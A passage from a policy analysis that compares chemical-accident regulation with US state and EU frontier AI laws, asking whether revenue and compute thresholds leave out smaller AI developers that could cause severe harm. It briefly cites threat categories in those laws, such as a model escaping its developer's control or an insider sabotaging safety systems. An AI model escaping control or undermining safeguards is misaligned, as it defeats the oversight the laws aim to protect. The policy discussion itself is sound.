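The same report also analyzes 2,023 sites belonging to 306 parent companies with public accounts, adjusting for the number of employees and the chemicals on site. Each extra billion dollars in the parent's sales was associated with a 1.9% lower risk of an accident and a 2.6% lower risk of injury. Each doubling of the parent's debt relative to equity was associated with a 12% higher risk of injury. Kleindorfer and colleagues explain the effect of debt with reasoning similar to the judgment-proof argument, since a heavily indebted company leaves more of the loss to its creditors.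 The effect of sales is small, however, and the analysis compares big companies with bigger ones, so it provides little evidence about a firm of 12 people.

Research on workplace deaths in general distinguishes more clearly between the size of a site and the size of the company that runs it. Mendeloff, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk*, found that the smallest workplaces had the highest death rates across US industry, but that company size made little difference once they took workplace size into account. Their employer, the research organisation RAND (2006), reported one exception among workplaces with fewer than 20 workers. Those run by businesses with 20 to 999 employees had death rates two to five times as high as those run by smaller or larger businesses. Small firms with a single location were among the safest of all.

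T2 was a small firm with a single location. But these studies count every kind of fatal workplace accident, including electrocutions, and a firm with an excellent record on those can still have a reactor explosion.

### Accidents outside the major-hazard rules

RMP sites now report far fewer accidents than they did in the 1990s. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen parts of the rule, gives 147 accidents at 12,396 sites in 2014 and 81 at 11,510 sites in 2023. The annual rate fell from 1.2 to 0.7 accidents per 100 sites, about a third of the rate in the table by Mannan and colleagues. These totals don't separate small sites from large ones.

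The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's database covers a wider range of sites. Painting & Coating Industry's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026) counted 133 serious releases in the database for 2025, up from 83 for 2021. The duty to report them only began in March 2020, so part of the rise may come from more companies learning about it. The database doesn't record how many of the 133 happened outside RMP. Subtracting the EPA's count from the Board's would not give that number either, because the two agencies define a reportable accident differently.

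French figures allow a rough comparison. The Ministère de la Transition écologique's *Bilan de l'action 2025 de l'inspection des installations classées* (2026) recorded 513 accidents in 2025 at industrial and agricultural sites under environmental regulation. Of these, 74 were at Seveso sites, which hold enough dangerous substances to come under the European Union's major-accident directive. The remaining 439, or 86%, were at other sites.

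The 1,299 Seveso sites had 5.7 accidents per 100 sites. The roughly 39,600 other sites that needed a permit or registration had at most 1.1 per 100. Their true rate was probably lower, since some of the 439 accidents outside Seveso sites may have happened at minor installations that only have to notify the authorities. A Seveso site was therefore at least five times as likely to have an accident, even though most accidents happened at other sites. The pattern is similar to the American one, but Seveso status depends on chemicals, not head count, and many of the other sites are farms or waste centres. The chemical and pharmaceutical industry accounted for only about a tenth of all the accidents and near misses on record.

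Non-Seveso sites' share of accidents has been fairly stable, at between 77% and 86% every year in the ten-year series in *Inventaire des incidents et accidents technologiques survenus en 2025* (2026), from BARPI, the French government's accident analysis bureau. The bureau also counts "major accidents", and recorded two in 2025. By definition these can only happen at Seveso sites, because they are the accidents that France must report under the Seveso directive. One was an explosion that killed two employees in an experimental workshop at a chemical plant near Lyon. If the same explosion had killed two people at a small firm outside the directive, it would not have counted as major. The list of major accidents therefore can't be used as evidence that severe accidents happen only at large, regulated sites.

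### How much the first premise can carry

The accidents at T2 and Concept Sciences establish the first premise, that small chemical operators have caused severe accidents, whatever the accident rate. In the EPA data, sites with 1 to 25 employees made up 58% of the locations but had 21% of the releases and three of the 33 deaths. For the sites covered, this contradicts two stronger claims that people sometimes read into the premise, that small operators cause most severe accidents and that a small plant is more dangerous than a large one. Nobody appears to have these figures for small chemical firms outside RMP.

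The table also gives a rough idea of what a size cut-off would have missed. A rule for sites with at least 100 employees would have applied to 22% of the sites, which had 63% of the releases and 28 of the 33 deaths. A regulator with few inspectors might reasonably start with those sites. But the rule would not have covered the other 37% of releases, including the one in Bogalusa.

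## Which AI developers the frontier laws cover

The argument's third premise is that frontier AI rules put their main duties on the largest developers. This is true of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only partly true of the European Union's AI Act, whose duties don't depend on revenue. All four laws leave out some developers, though not always because they are small.

### California's two tiers

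SB 53 gives every frontier developer a short set of duties. It adds a longer set for large frontier developers, which are those that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The table uses AGORA's copy of the law.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A short transparency report with each new model | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments with each new model |
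| Reports to the authorities | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company, normally every three months |
| Honesty | No materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | No materially misleading statements about following the framework |
| Employees | No retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers | An anonymous internal channel for such reports |
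| Civil penalty | None in SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |

A large frontier developer's most important duty is to write a safety framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk, uses outside assessors, and protects the model from theft. SB 53 sets no standard for any of this, but a company that breaks its own framework can face a fine. PSM similarly requires a hazard analysis but leaves much of the content to the company.

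A developer in the lower tier does not have to assess its model for dangerous capabilities. Its transparency report can consist of a web address, a way to contact the developer, a release date, and a few lines on the model's languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions. T2's owners could have filled in a similar form for their gasoline additive without learning anything about the second reaction.

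Developers in the lower tier have even fewer duties if they do not release their models. A developer has to publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others, and only large developers have to tell the state about risks from internal use. A laboratory may have little revenue because it has not released anything. Such a laboratory would still have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect whistleblowers' rights, but it would not have to publish anything about its model.

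SB 53 also sets no fine for a lower-tier developer that fails to report an incident. Employees can sue if the developer retaliates against them. California's general unfair competition law, which lets prosecutors sue over unlawful business practices, might offer another way to enforce the developer's other duties.

Both tiers set the same high threshold for a catastrophe. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. An accident on the scale of T2's, which killed four people and injured 32, would fall below this threshold. Developers might still have to report it as a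 critical safety incident, because that category includes any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or injury.

### How California narrowed the law

An earlier version of SB 53 would have covered more companies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on September 11, 2025, legislators amended the bill to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million, removed foundation models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the new maximum penalty for each violation is 0.2% of annual revenue.

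They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. This could matter if developers hire outside firms to test or train their models, since a contractor's employee may be the first to notice a problem, as can happen at a chemical plant.

California's final law also makes the thresholds harder to correct than an earlier version did. The earlier version let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Under the final law, the legislature has to pass a new law to change the definitions. The state's Department of Technology reviews them every year and sends the legislature recommendations, with the first review due by January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces as it puts the law into practice.

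The legislature acknowledged in finding (n) that the law might leave out dangerous developers. The finding states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future, and that the state may then need additional legislation. But a finding only explains why legislators acted and creates no duties. This one does not specify what evidence would show that more legislation was needed, or require anyone to look for it.

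The yearly review is not well suited to that job. SB 53 requires the department to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on models at the frontier, and that of "large frontier developer" on well-resourced companies. As training runs grow, following those instructions will tend to raise the compute threshold. Finding (n) describes cases like a small firm with a dangerous model two years behind the frontier, but a department that followed its instructions closely would have little reason to recommend covering that firm.

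California's incident reports may not reveal the problem either. The public can report critical safety incidents, but the definition covers only those involving frontier models. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents with their less powerful models, but does not address companies that have no frontier model. California's data could therefore have the same gap as the EPA's accident data, which left out firms like T2 because they never had to file.

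### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 measured size differently. According to JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. Under that test, a laboratory with no customers could have counted as a large developer.

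That version also covered some smaller models made by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. Such a model counted if its compute cost more than $5 million. Its developer still had to pass the $100 million test to count as large, so a start-up whose only model was a $6 million distilled one would not have been covered. But the provision did reflect the fact that a model can be dangerous without a huge training run of its own.

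Hochul had complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. They also removed the provision on distilled models. A laboratory that spends heavily but earns little now has only the light duties instead of the main ones.

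The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but only large ones face civil penalties for breaking the main duties. The text has no counterpart to California's finding (n). A new office in the state's financial regulator can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, apparently for developers in either tier. It could therefore require more of small frontier developers without new legislation, although the text doesn't expressly let it change the thresholds. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research, however much compute they use.

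Illinois uses the same two thresholds. Its law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but some duties, including independent audits, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large frontier developer to hire an auditor with no financial interest in it every year, give the auditor access to unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty begins.

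Audits could reduce an inspection gap, since an outsider would check whether the company follows its own framework. Smaller frontier developers don't have to have a framework or an audit, and, as in the other two states, the main penalties don't apply to them. Another Illinois bill repeated California's finding about smaller companies, but the Senate's version of SB 315 contains no findings.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as their common core. The laws are even more alike in which developers they cover, since a developer that falls below the thresholds in one state falls below them in all three.

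### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The threshold is also less rigid than the American one. A developer above it can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users. The Commission can therefore bring a dangerous model under the rules without new legislation, but only if it is a general-purpose model.

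### Four developers

Four imaginary companies illustrate the effect of these definitions. The first is a large incumbent with billions in revenue and a model trained with well over 10^26 operations. The second is a laboratory that has raised $3 billion from investors, trained a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and earned $40 million last year. The third is a small firm that adapts another company's open model, whose weights (its adjustable numbers) anyone can download. The fourth makes a specialised model for designing proteins.

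| Developer | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois, from 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large incumbent | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties, with audits from 2028 | Full duties |
| Well-funded laboratory | Light duties | Light duties | Light duties | Full duties |
| Firm adapting an open model | None | None | Probably none | Usually not the systemic-risk duties |
| Maker of a biology model | None | None | None | No general-purpose model duties |

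The well-funded laboratory falls into a size-threshold gap in the three states because investment does not count as revenue. Even if its revenue passed $500 million in March 2027, it would remain in the lower tier until January 2028. The laws count the revenue of a developer's affiliates, meaning companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. A rich company therefore can't avoid the main duties by training its model in a small subsidiary. But it could hold a minority stake in an independent laboratory, or buy most of what that laboratory produces, without its own revenue counting toward the laboratory's total.

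It is hard to name a real company in this position with confidence, because private companies often keep their revenue secret and developers do not have to include training compute in their transparency reports. New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large frontier developers that register with them, but neither law requires a list of the smaller ones. A regulator might not know that a smaller developer exists unless that developer releases a model or reports an incident. The states may therefore fail to check whether smaller developers meet the few duties that do apply to them.

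The size threshold also misses the firm that adapts an open model, but for a different reason. Suppose the original developer used 5 × 10^26 operations to train the model, and the small firm used 10^23 to fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). The result may keep nearly all of the original's abilities, but the small firm used only a thousandth of the compute that would make it a frontier developer.

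SB 53 counts the compute used for both the original training and later changes, so the adapted model may still be a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much compute, and the small firm has not. Illinois uses somewhat looser wording. An earlier amendment there made the status of people who modify a frontier model depend on whether they met the definition of a frontier developer for the modified model, but the version the Senate passed omits that sentence. In the EU, Commission guidance from 2025 generally treats a firm as the provider of a modified model only if the modification took more than a third of the original's training compute, and the firm in this example used one five-thousandth.

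The original developer keeps its duties for its own model, but it may know nothing about the adapting firm's changes. It understands how it trained the model and what safeguards it added, while the adapting firm knows what it changed and who uses the result. Knowledge was similarly divided between MFG Chemical and its client. None of the three state laws requires the adapting firm to find out whether its changes removed a safeguard.

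The biology model falls into a hazard-definition gap, as T2's process did, because the state laws cover only general-purpose foundation models. Their definition of catastrophic risk explicitly includes help with biological weapons, but they leave out a type of model that might contribute to that harm. Even a large frontier developer's framework need only cover its frontier models, so it could leave out a specialised biology model built by the same company. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have the same limitation, and the AI Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

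A legislature would need different fixes for these omissions. Lowering the revenue threshold would cover the laboratory, and lowering the compute threshold might cover some firms that adapt models. Neither change would cover the biology company unless the legislature also changed the law's definition of a covered model.

### What still applies to exempt developers

A developer outside the frontier laws can still be sued if its carelessness injures someone, face a consumer protection case if it misleads customers, or be prosecuted if it knowingly helps a criminal. The duties in all three state laws add to existing ones and do not limit existing rights or remedies. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits based on their frontier laws, but victims can still sue under ordinary law.

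The general duties that probably applied to T2 did not specify what an inexperienced firm should do, and negligence law has the same weakness. It requires reasonable care, but a small AI developer may not learn what a court considers reasonable until after an accident. The frameworks that large developers publish could help, because a court might treat them as evidence of what careful companies do. But an exempt firm would probably argue that it could not afford the same precautions.

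An exempt firm may also have too little money to pay the damages a court orders. A firm with $10 million in assets could pay for only 1% of $1 billion in damage, the threshold for catastrophe in the state laws. It might have insurance, but none of the three state laws requires it.

### Federal proposals

Congress may replace the state laws before anyone learns how well they work. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced a later version, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Senator Maria Cantwell has her own framework. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI* (Londono, 2026) argued in October that any federal law should replace the state rules with a single set of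 national rules.

Anthropic had been circulating a competing draft privately to lawmakers until Politico published it on October 16. The draft would let the Commerce Department block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk. The harm would have to meet the same threshold as in California, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would check developers' models and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

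Safety advocates objected strongly. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because evaluators could certify themselves and the government would find it harder to stop a dangerous model. He credited it with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. On October 20 the document was still a discussion draft, and Anthropic had said it would rewrite the section on state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough".

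Whether federal law overrides state law may matter more for small developers than the dispute over evaluators. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state frontier AI laws, including all three discussed here. Hashim also notes that Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so stronger rules would have to come from Congress. California could still try to pass the additional legislation that finding (n) anticipates, but a court might first have to decide whether a law about smaller developers, or about models behind the frontier, was a law about "frontier AI".

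## Reasons for and against covering only the largest AI developers

The best case for covering only the largest AI developers is that governments know little about frontier AI and have few people to find out more. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should therefore concentrate on the handful of companies building the most powerful systems. This argument doesn't depend on small developers being harmless. Ball co-wrote the paper before he joined the White House science office.

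### A rule based on spending

Under a model-based trigger, a company's duties begin when it trains a model with certain properties, usually one that uses more than a set amount of compute. An entity-based trigger depends on characteristics of the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and would count only spending on broad, general-purpose models.

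One argument for regulating AI developers rather than individual models is that developers resemble banks. A drug that is safe when it leaves the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can suddenly become risky if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the whole bank. An AI developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. A rule about models would miss both failures because neither is a property of a model.

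Models can also be dangerous in combination, as sodium and diglyme were at T2. A company might own a highly capable autonomous agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has some. A regulator who examined each model separately might approve both and miss the danger.

### Problems with counting compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to compute thresholds mainly because training compute is no longer a good guide to what a model can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. It does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer, so part of its ability comes from compute used after training, which a training threshold doesn't count. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. A company can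 also have dozens of small models work together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that this is safer than using one large model.

Compute is also hard to count. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or let a model go on learning after release. Legislators have to decide which of these operations count, and states may decide differently. A company can use any ambiguity to argue that its model falls just below the threshold.

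Over time, a fixed computing threshold also covers too much, because computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies start to train models that pass it. A regulator could keep raising the threshold, but would need to understand the technology well enough to know when. Company spending changes more slowly, and a legislator with no technical background can follow it.

A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous capabilities. This comes closest to measuring the hazard itself, but it gives developers a reason not to look for such capabilities. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 proposal from an advocacy group, would start with compute and spending thresholds and later move to a definition based on capabilities. Government examiners would test covered developers' models themselves, which removes much of the incentive not to look. But they would examine only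 developers the law already covered, so a small firm outside it could remain unaware of its model's dangers, as T2 was unaware of its second reaction.

Spending is also a proxy for danger, and it stops working if somebody finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

### Where to send the experts

Ball and Ramakrishnan think expertise would be scarce even if money were not. Suppose a regulator hires 50 people who understand frontier AI. If the law covers ten developers, the regulator can assign five specialists to each. If it covers 500, each specialist has ten developers to watch and will probably do little more than read their paperwork.

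ARI takes a similar view. It would copy the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest US banks and limit coverage to a few well-resourced developers. Even so, it expects the government may eventually need accredited private examiners to help with the workload.

The EPA's chemical accident data give some support to covering only the largest developers, since inspectors who visited only sites with at least 100 employees would have covered most of the releases. Missing the rest is reasonable if those accidents are no worse than the ones at larger sites, but not if a single missed accident could kill thousands of people.

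### Subsidiaries and outside contractors

A company could try to escape a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, each spending $900 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law can already deal with this. Courts can sometimes hold owners responsible for what their companies do, labour law can treat closely connected firms as a single employer, and banking regulators look at who controls a firm. Such a scheme would also be easy to spot, since very few companies work at the frontier.

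This answer is convincing for subsidiaries, but it doesn't address independent contractors. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned in *More on SB 53* (2025) that size thresholds can favour large buyers who outsource a regulated activity to smaller, exempt firms. Chemical companies can gain from contract manufacturing in the same way, as the judgment-proof argument predicts.

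SB 53 limits this kind of outsourcing for the most expensive training runs, perhaps by accident. A contractor's fees are revenue, so a contractor that charged more than $500 million for a training run would itself become a large frontier developer the following year. Outsourcing would work better for cheaper runs. A spending test might also cover the client, because paying someone else to develop a model is arguably still spending on AI research and development.

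Chilson expects most large companies to license a frontier model and customise it, which SB 53 does not cover. They would do that even without the law, because building their own model would cost far more. A regulator would therefore find it hard to tell a company that was avoiding the law from one that was just buying software.

### Dangerous models behind the frontier

Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may cover too little, because dangerous capabilities might spread so widely that models far behind the frontier could help many people make biological weapons. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate those models.

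Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that if only a few firms behind the frontier were building dangerous systems, a separate entity-based rule could cover them, though they doubt the number would stay small for long. Governments could also restrict who may own or use powerful models, but this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about protecting critical infrastructure against attack. They also argue that the leading developers would need their own rules even if other firms were building dangerous systems, because the most advanced systems would still carry risks that others did not.

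*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published three weeks earlier, calls generic developer-level thresholds generally undesirable and uses DeepSeek as a counterexample. The example is a strong objection to thresholds based on number of employees, but a weaker one to thresholds based on spending, since a company with few employees can spend a great deal on computing. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million, excluding earlier research. By its own figures, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is below even the European threshold, so DeepSeek is as much a counterexample to compute thresholds as to thresholds based on company size. The California experts accept that thresholds are imperfect but necessary, and advise policymakers to be ready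 to change what a threshold measures as well as where it is set.

In *More on SB 53*, Chilson criticizes the law's revenue test more directly, writing that a model "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it." The revenue also doesn't have to come from AI. He cites a count of about 9,100 US companies with annual sales above $500 million, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. Any of these companies would have the full duties if it trained a frontier model, while a laboratory with $40 million in revenue would have only the light duties for an identical model.

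The table applies four possible tests to three imaginary developers. The laboratory is the well-funded one from the earlier comparison, whose model took 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Test | Laboratory with $40 million in revenue | Bank with $10 billion in revenue and the same model | Start-up with a dangerous model trained on 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's test for full duties | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
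| Ball and Ramakrishnan: $1 billion a year on AI research | Covered if it spends that much | Covered if it spends that much | Not covered |
| ARI: 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | Probably covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| 10^25 operations and no other test | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

The first three tests differ on whether they cover the laboratory and the bank, but none of the four covers the start-up. Basing coverage on spending instead of revenue would address Chilson's complaint about inconsistency, but not the problem of small, efficient and dangerous models.

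Chilson doesn't want to extend SB 53 to start-ups. He thinks the risks are small, that the law would do little to reduce them, and that its costs exceed its benefits for firms of every size. His point about revenue is sound whether or not those views are right. People can use it to argue for covering small developers if they think the duties are worthwhile, or for repeal if they think the duties are useless. Chilson also acknowledges the usual defence of the exemption, that compliance is expensive and that a law without an exemption might protect incumbents from competition.

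### Compliance costs and competition

Much of the cost of compliance is about the same whatever the firm's size, because every firm has to write a safety framework, run tests and pay an auditor. If this cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 12.5% from one earning $40 million. If the expense keeps new firms out, a safety law may reduce competition for the companies it was meant to control.

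David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, made this argument against the federal bill that Anthropic had drafted. In an October post, partly reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he questioned whether the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations was still the frontier. He thought some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 he added that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times as many, and that richer laboratories could absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

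Invented prices illustrate how much this could matter. If a run of 10^27 operations costs $1.5 billion, a run of 10^25 costs $15 million at the same price per operation. A $5 million compliance bill would add 0.3% to the cost of the larger run and 33% to the cost of the smaller one. If computing prices then fell by 30% a year, the smaller run would cost about $2.5 million after five years, half as much as compliance.

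Anthropic does not seem to have answered Sacks directly on the 10^25 line. *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Amodei, the company's chief executive, said in August that its proposals exempt smaller firms and aim to give them an advantage, but this was two months before the draft leaked. In October, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to several other criticisms of the draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was probably "time to re-evaluate thresholds", but Cimino meant the amount of harm that counts as a catastrophe, not the amount of compute.

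Other proposals answer this better by adding a second test. ARI would cover only developers that also spend $100 million a year on training. The FRONTIER Act's main duties apply to developers with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A start-up with a $15 million training run would meet neither test. Sacks's objection is therefore strong against a low compute threshold used alone, but weak against regulating the frontier. His view on that point is close to Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

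Supporters of wider coverage would reply that a model with a hundredth of the leading models' compute may still be dangerous, and that the law should cover it if so. Sacks's comparison shows only that such a model is smaller than the leading ones, which does not establish that it is safe.

Both sides also cite evidence from people with an interest in the outcome. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* takes OpenAI's and Anthropic's endorsements of the Illinois law as a sign that compliance won't be onerous. The endorsements suggest that large companies can afford to comply, but such companies might also welcome a cost that hurt their rivals more. The venture capital firm a16z argues that thresholds based on compute or training costs won't spare start-ups, and that revenue thresholds might. It invests in start-ups, and a revenue threshold would most help those that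 raise and spend a lot of money long before they earn any.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on government approval. The European Union will have both its AI Act and strict product liability rules, which start on December 9, 2026. But small developers are more likely to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe, so a country that regulated only its largest developers and left the rest to lawsuits would be relying on lawsuits where they deter least.

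### What economists know about exemptions

Small-business exemptions were controversial long before AI. Steven Bradford, a law professor, analysed the case for them in *Does Size Matter?* (2004). If compliance has a large fixed cost, and a rule does more good at bigger firms, then below some size it costs more to cover a firm than the coverage is worth. In a simple version, compliance costs a fixed amount F plus v per dollar of revenue, and prevents harm worth b per dollar of revenue. Covering a firm with revenue R is worthwhile if

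bR > F + vR, or R > F/(b − v)

If the rule costs $2 million per firm plus one cent per dollar of revenue, and brings a benefit of three cents per dollar of revenue, it should start at $100 million in revenue.

This reasoning works well for something like payroll rules, where a firm with ten times as many workers can do roughly ten times as much harm. It fails when the possible harm has little to do with revenue. If compliance would prevent the same expected harm whoever trained the model, its benefit is also fixed, and a low-revenue developer should be exempt only if complying costs more than that benefit.

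Richard Pierce, another law professor, argued against special treatment for small firms in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998), partly because they often do more harm for their size. In the chemical data, small firms have more injuries per employee, but large sites have more releases per site. AI doesn't yet have an accident record that could settle the question.

Exemptions also give firms a reason to stay small. *More on SB 53* mentions France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) found an unusual number of firms just below that threshold, and estimated that the laws cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues later found that the cluster was much smaller in payroll records than in the firms' own declarations, so some firms had apparently declared fewer employees than they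 had.

A financial threshold can have similar effects. For a time, the United States exempted listed companies from certain checks on their financial controls if outside investors held less than $75 million of their shares. Feng Gao, Joanna Shuang Wu and Jerold Zimmerman (2009) found that these companies invested less and paid out more cash than comparable firms, as one would expect if they were trying to stay below the threshold.

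A revenue threshold may distort AI companies' decisions less, because the successful ones grow fast. Suppose a firm must spend $5 million a year on compliance once its annual revenue reaches $500 million, and it keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar it earns. It would then make more profit just below the threshold than anywhere between $500 million and $525 million. A firm that doubles its revenue every year would pass through that range in less than four weeks, and few investors would want it to stop growing to avoid the expense.

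Compute thresholds are easier to avoid, because a developer chooses the size of a training run in advance and would lose very little capability by stopping at 99% of the threshold.

### Where the two sides part

This dispute depends more on how fast dangerous capabilities spread than on any principle about small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would be inadequate once such capabilities were widespread, and California's legislators said much the same in SB 53. A legislature will have time to see the problem coming and pass another law if small developers take five years to match what the largest can do now, but if they take six months, a legislature that waits for evidence will probably act too late.

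The cost of compliance also depends on the rule, though the two sides tend to argue about it as a single expense. Reporting a serious incident costs a firm almost nothing until it has one, while a thorough yearly audit might cost a small firm more than its training run. Making audits cheaper doesn't necessarily solve this. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI, who expects that if evaluators can certify themselves, they will compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A small developer could afford such an audit but might learn nothing from it.

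The last disagreement is about how much regulators can learn about small developers by watching large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan think one of the main purposes of regulation at this stage is to find out what the risks are. If new dangers appear first at the frontier, an official who sees them there has some warning before smaller firms run into them. The history of T2's gasoline additive supports this argument, because Afton, the large producer, already understood how the material behaved. A regulator who had learned this from Afton could have warned T2 without inspecting it.

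But the warning would have had to reach a firm that the regulator might not have known existed, and the large company would have had to encounter the danger first. A small developer working on specialised biology models may find a method that no frontier laboratory has tried, in which case it could not learn from a larger developer's experience.

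## Whether smaller AI developers can cause severe harm

A smaller AI developer could do severe harm by catching up with what the largest developers' models could do some months earlier, by building a narrow model that is dangerous in one field, or by handling an ordinary model carelessly. There is more evidence about catching up than about the other two, though most of the companies doing it are not very small.

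The explosion at T2 caused severe harm but fell below the state laws' threshold for a catastrophe. The argument's fourth premise refers only to severe harm, whereas legislators designed the main duties on large developers to prevent catastrophes. Proof that small firms cause severe harm would therefore not be enough to show that those duties should apply to them.

### How far behind the followers are

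Researchers usually measure the lag by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and change. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) and the research group Epoch AI both use general indexes of ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* both measure hacking ability.

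| What the test measures | Source | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, average from January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months |
| General ability on December 3, 2026 | Raschka | 93 days, or 177 for the best US model |
| Length of task | Mozilla | About 4.4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |

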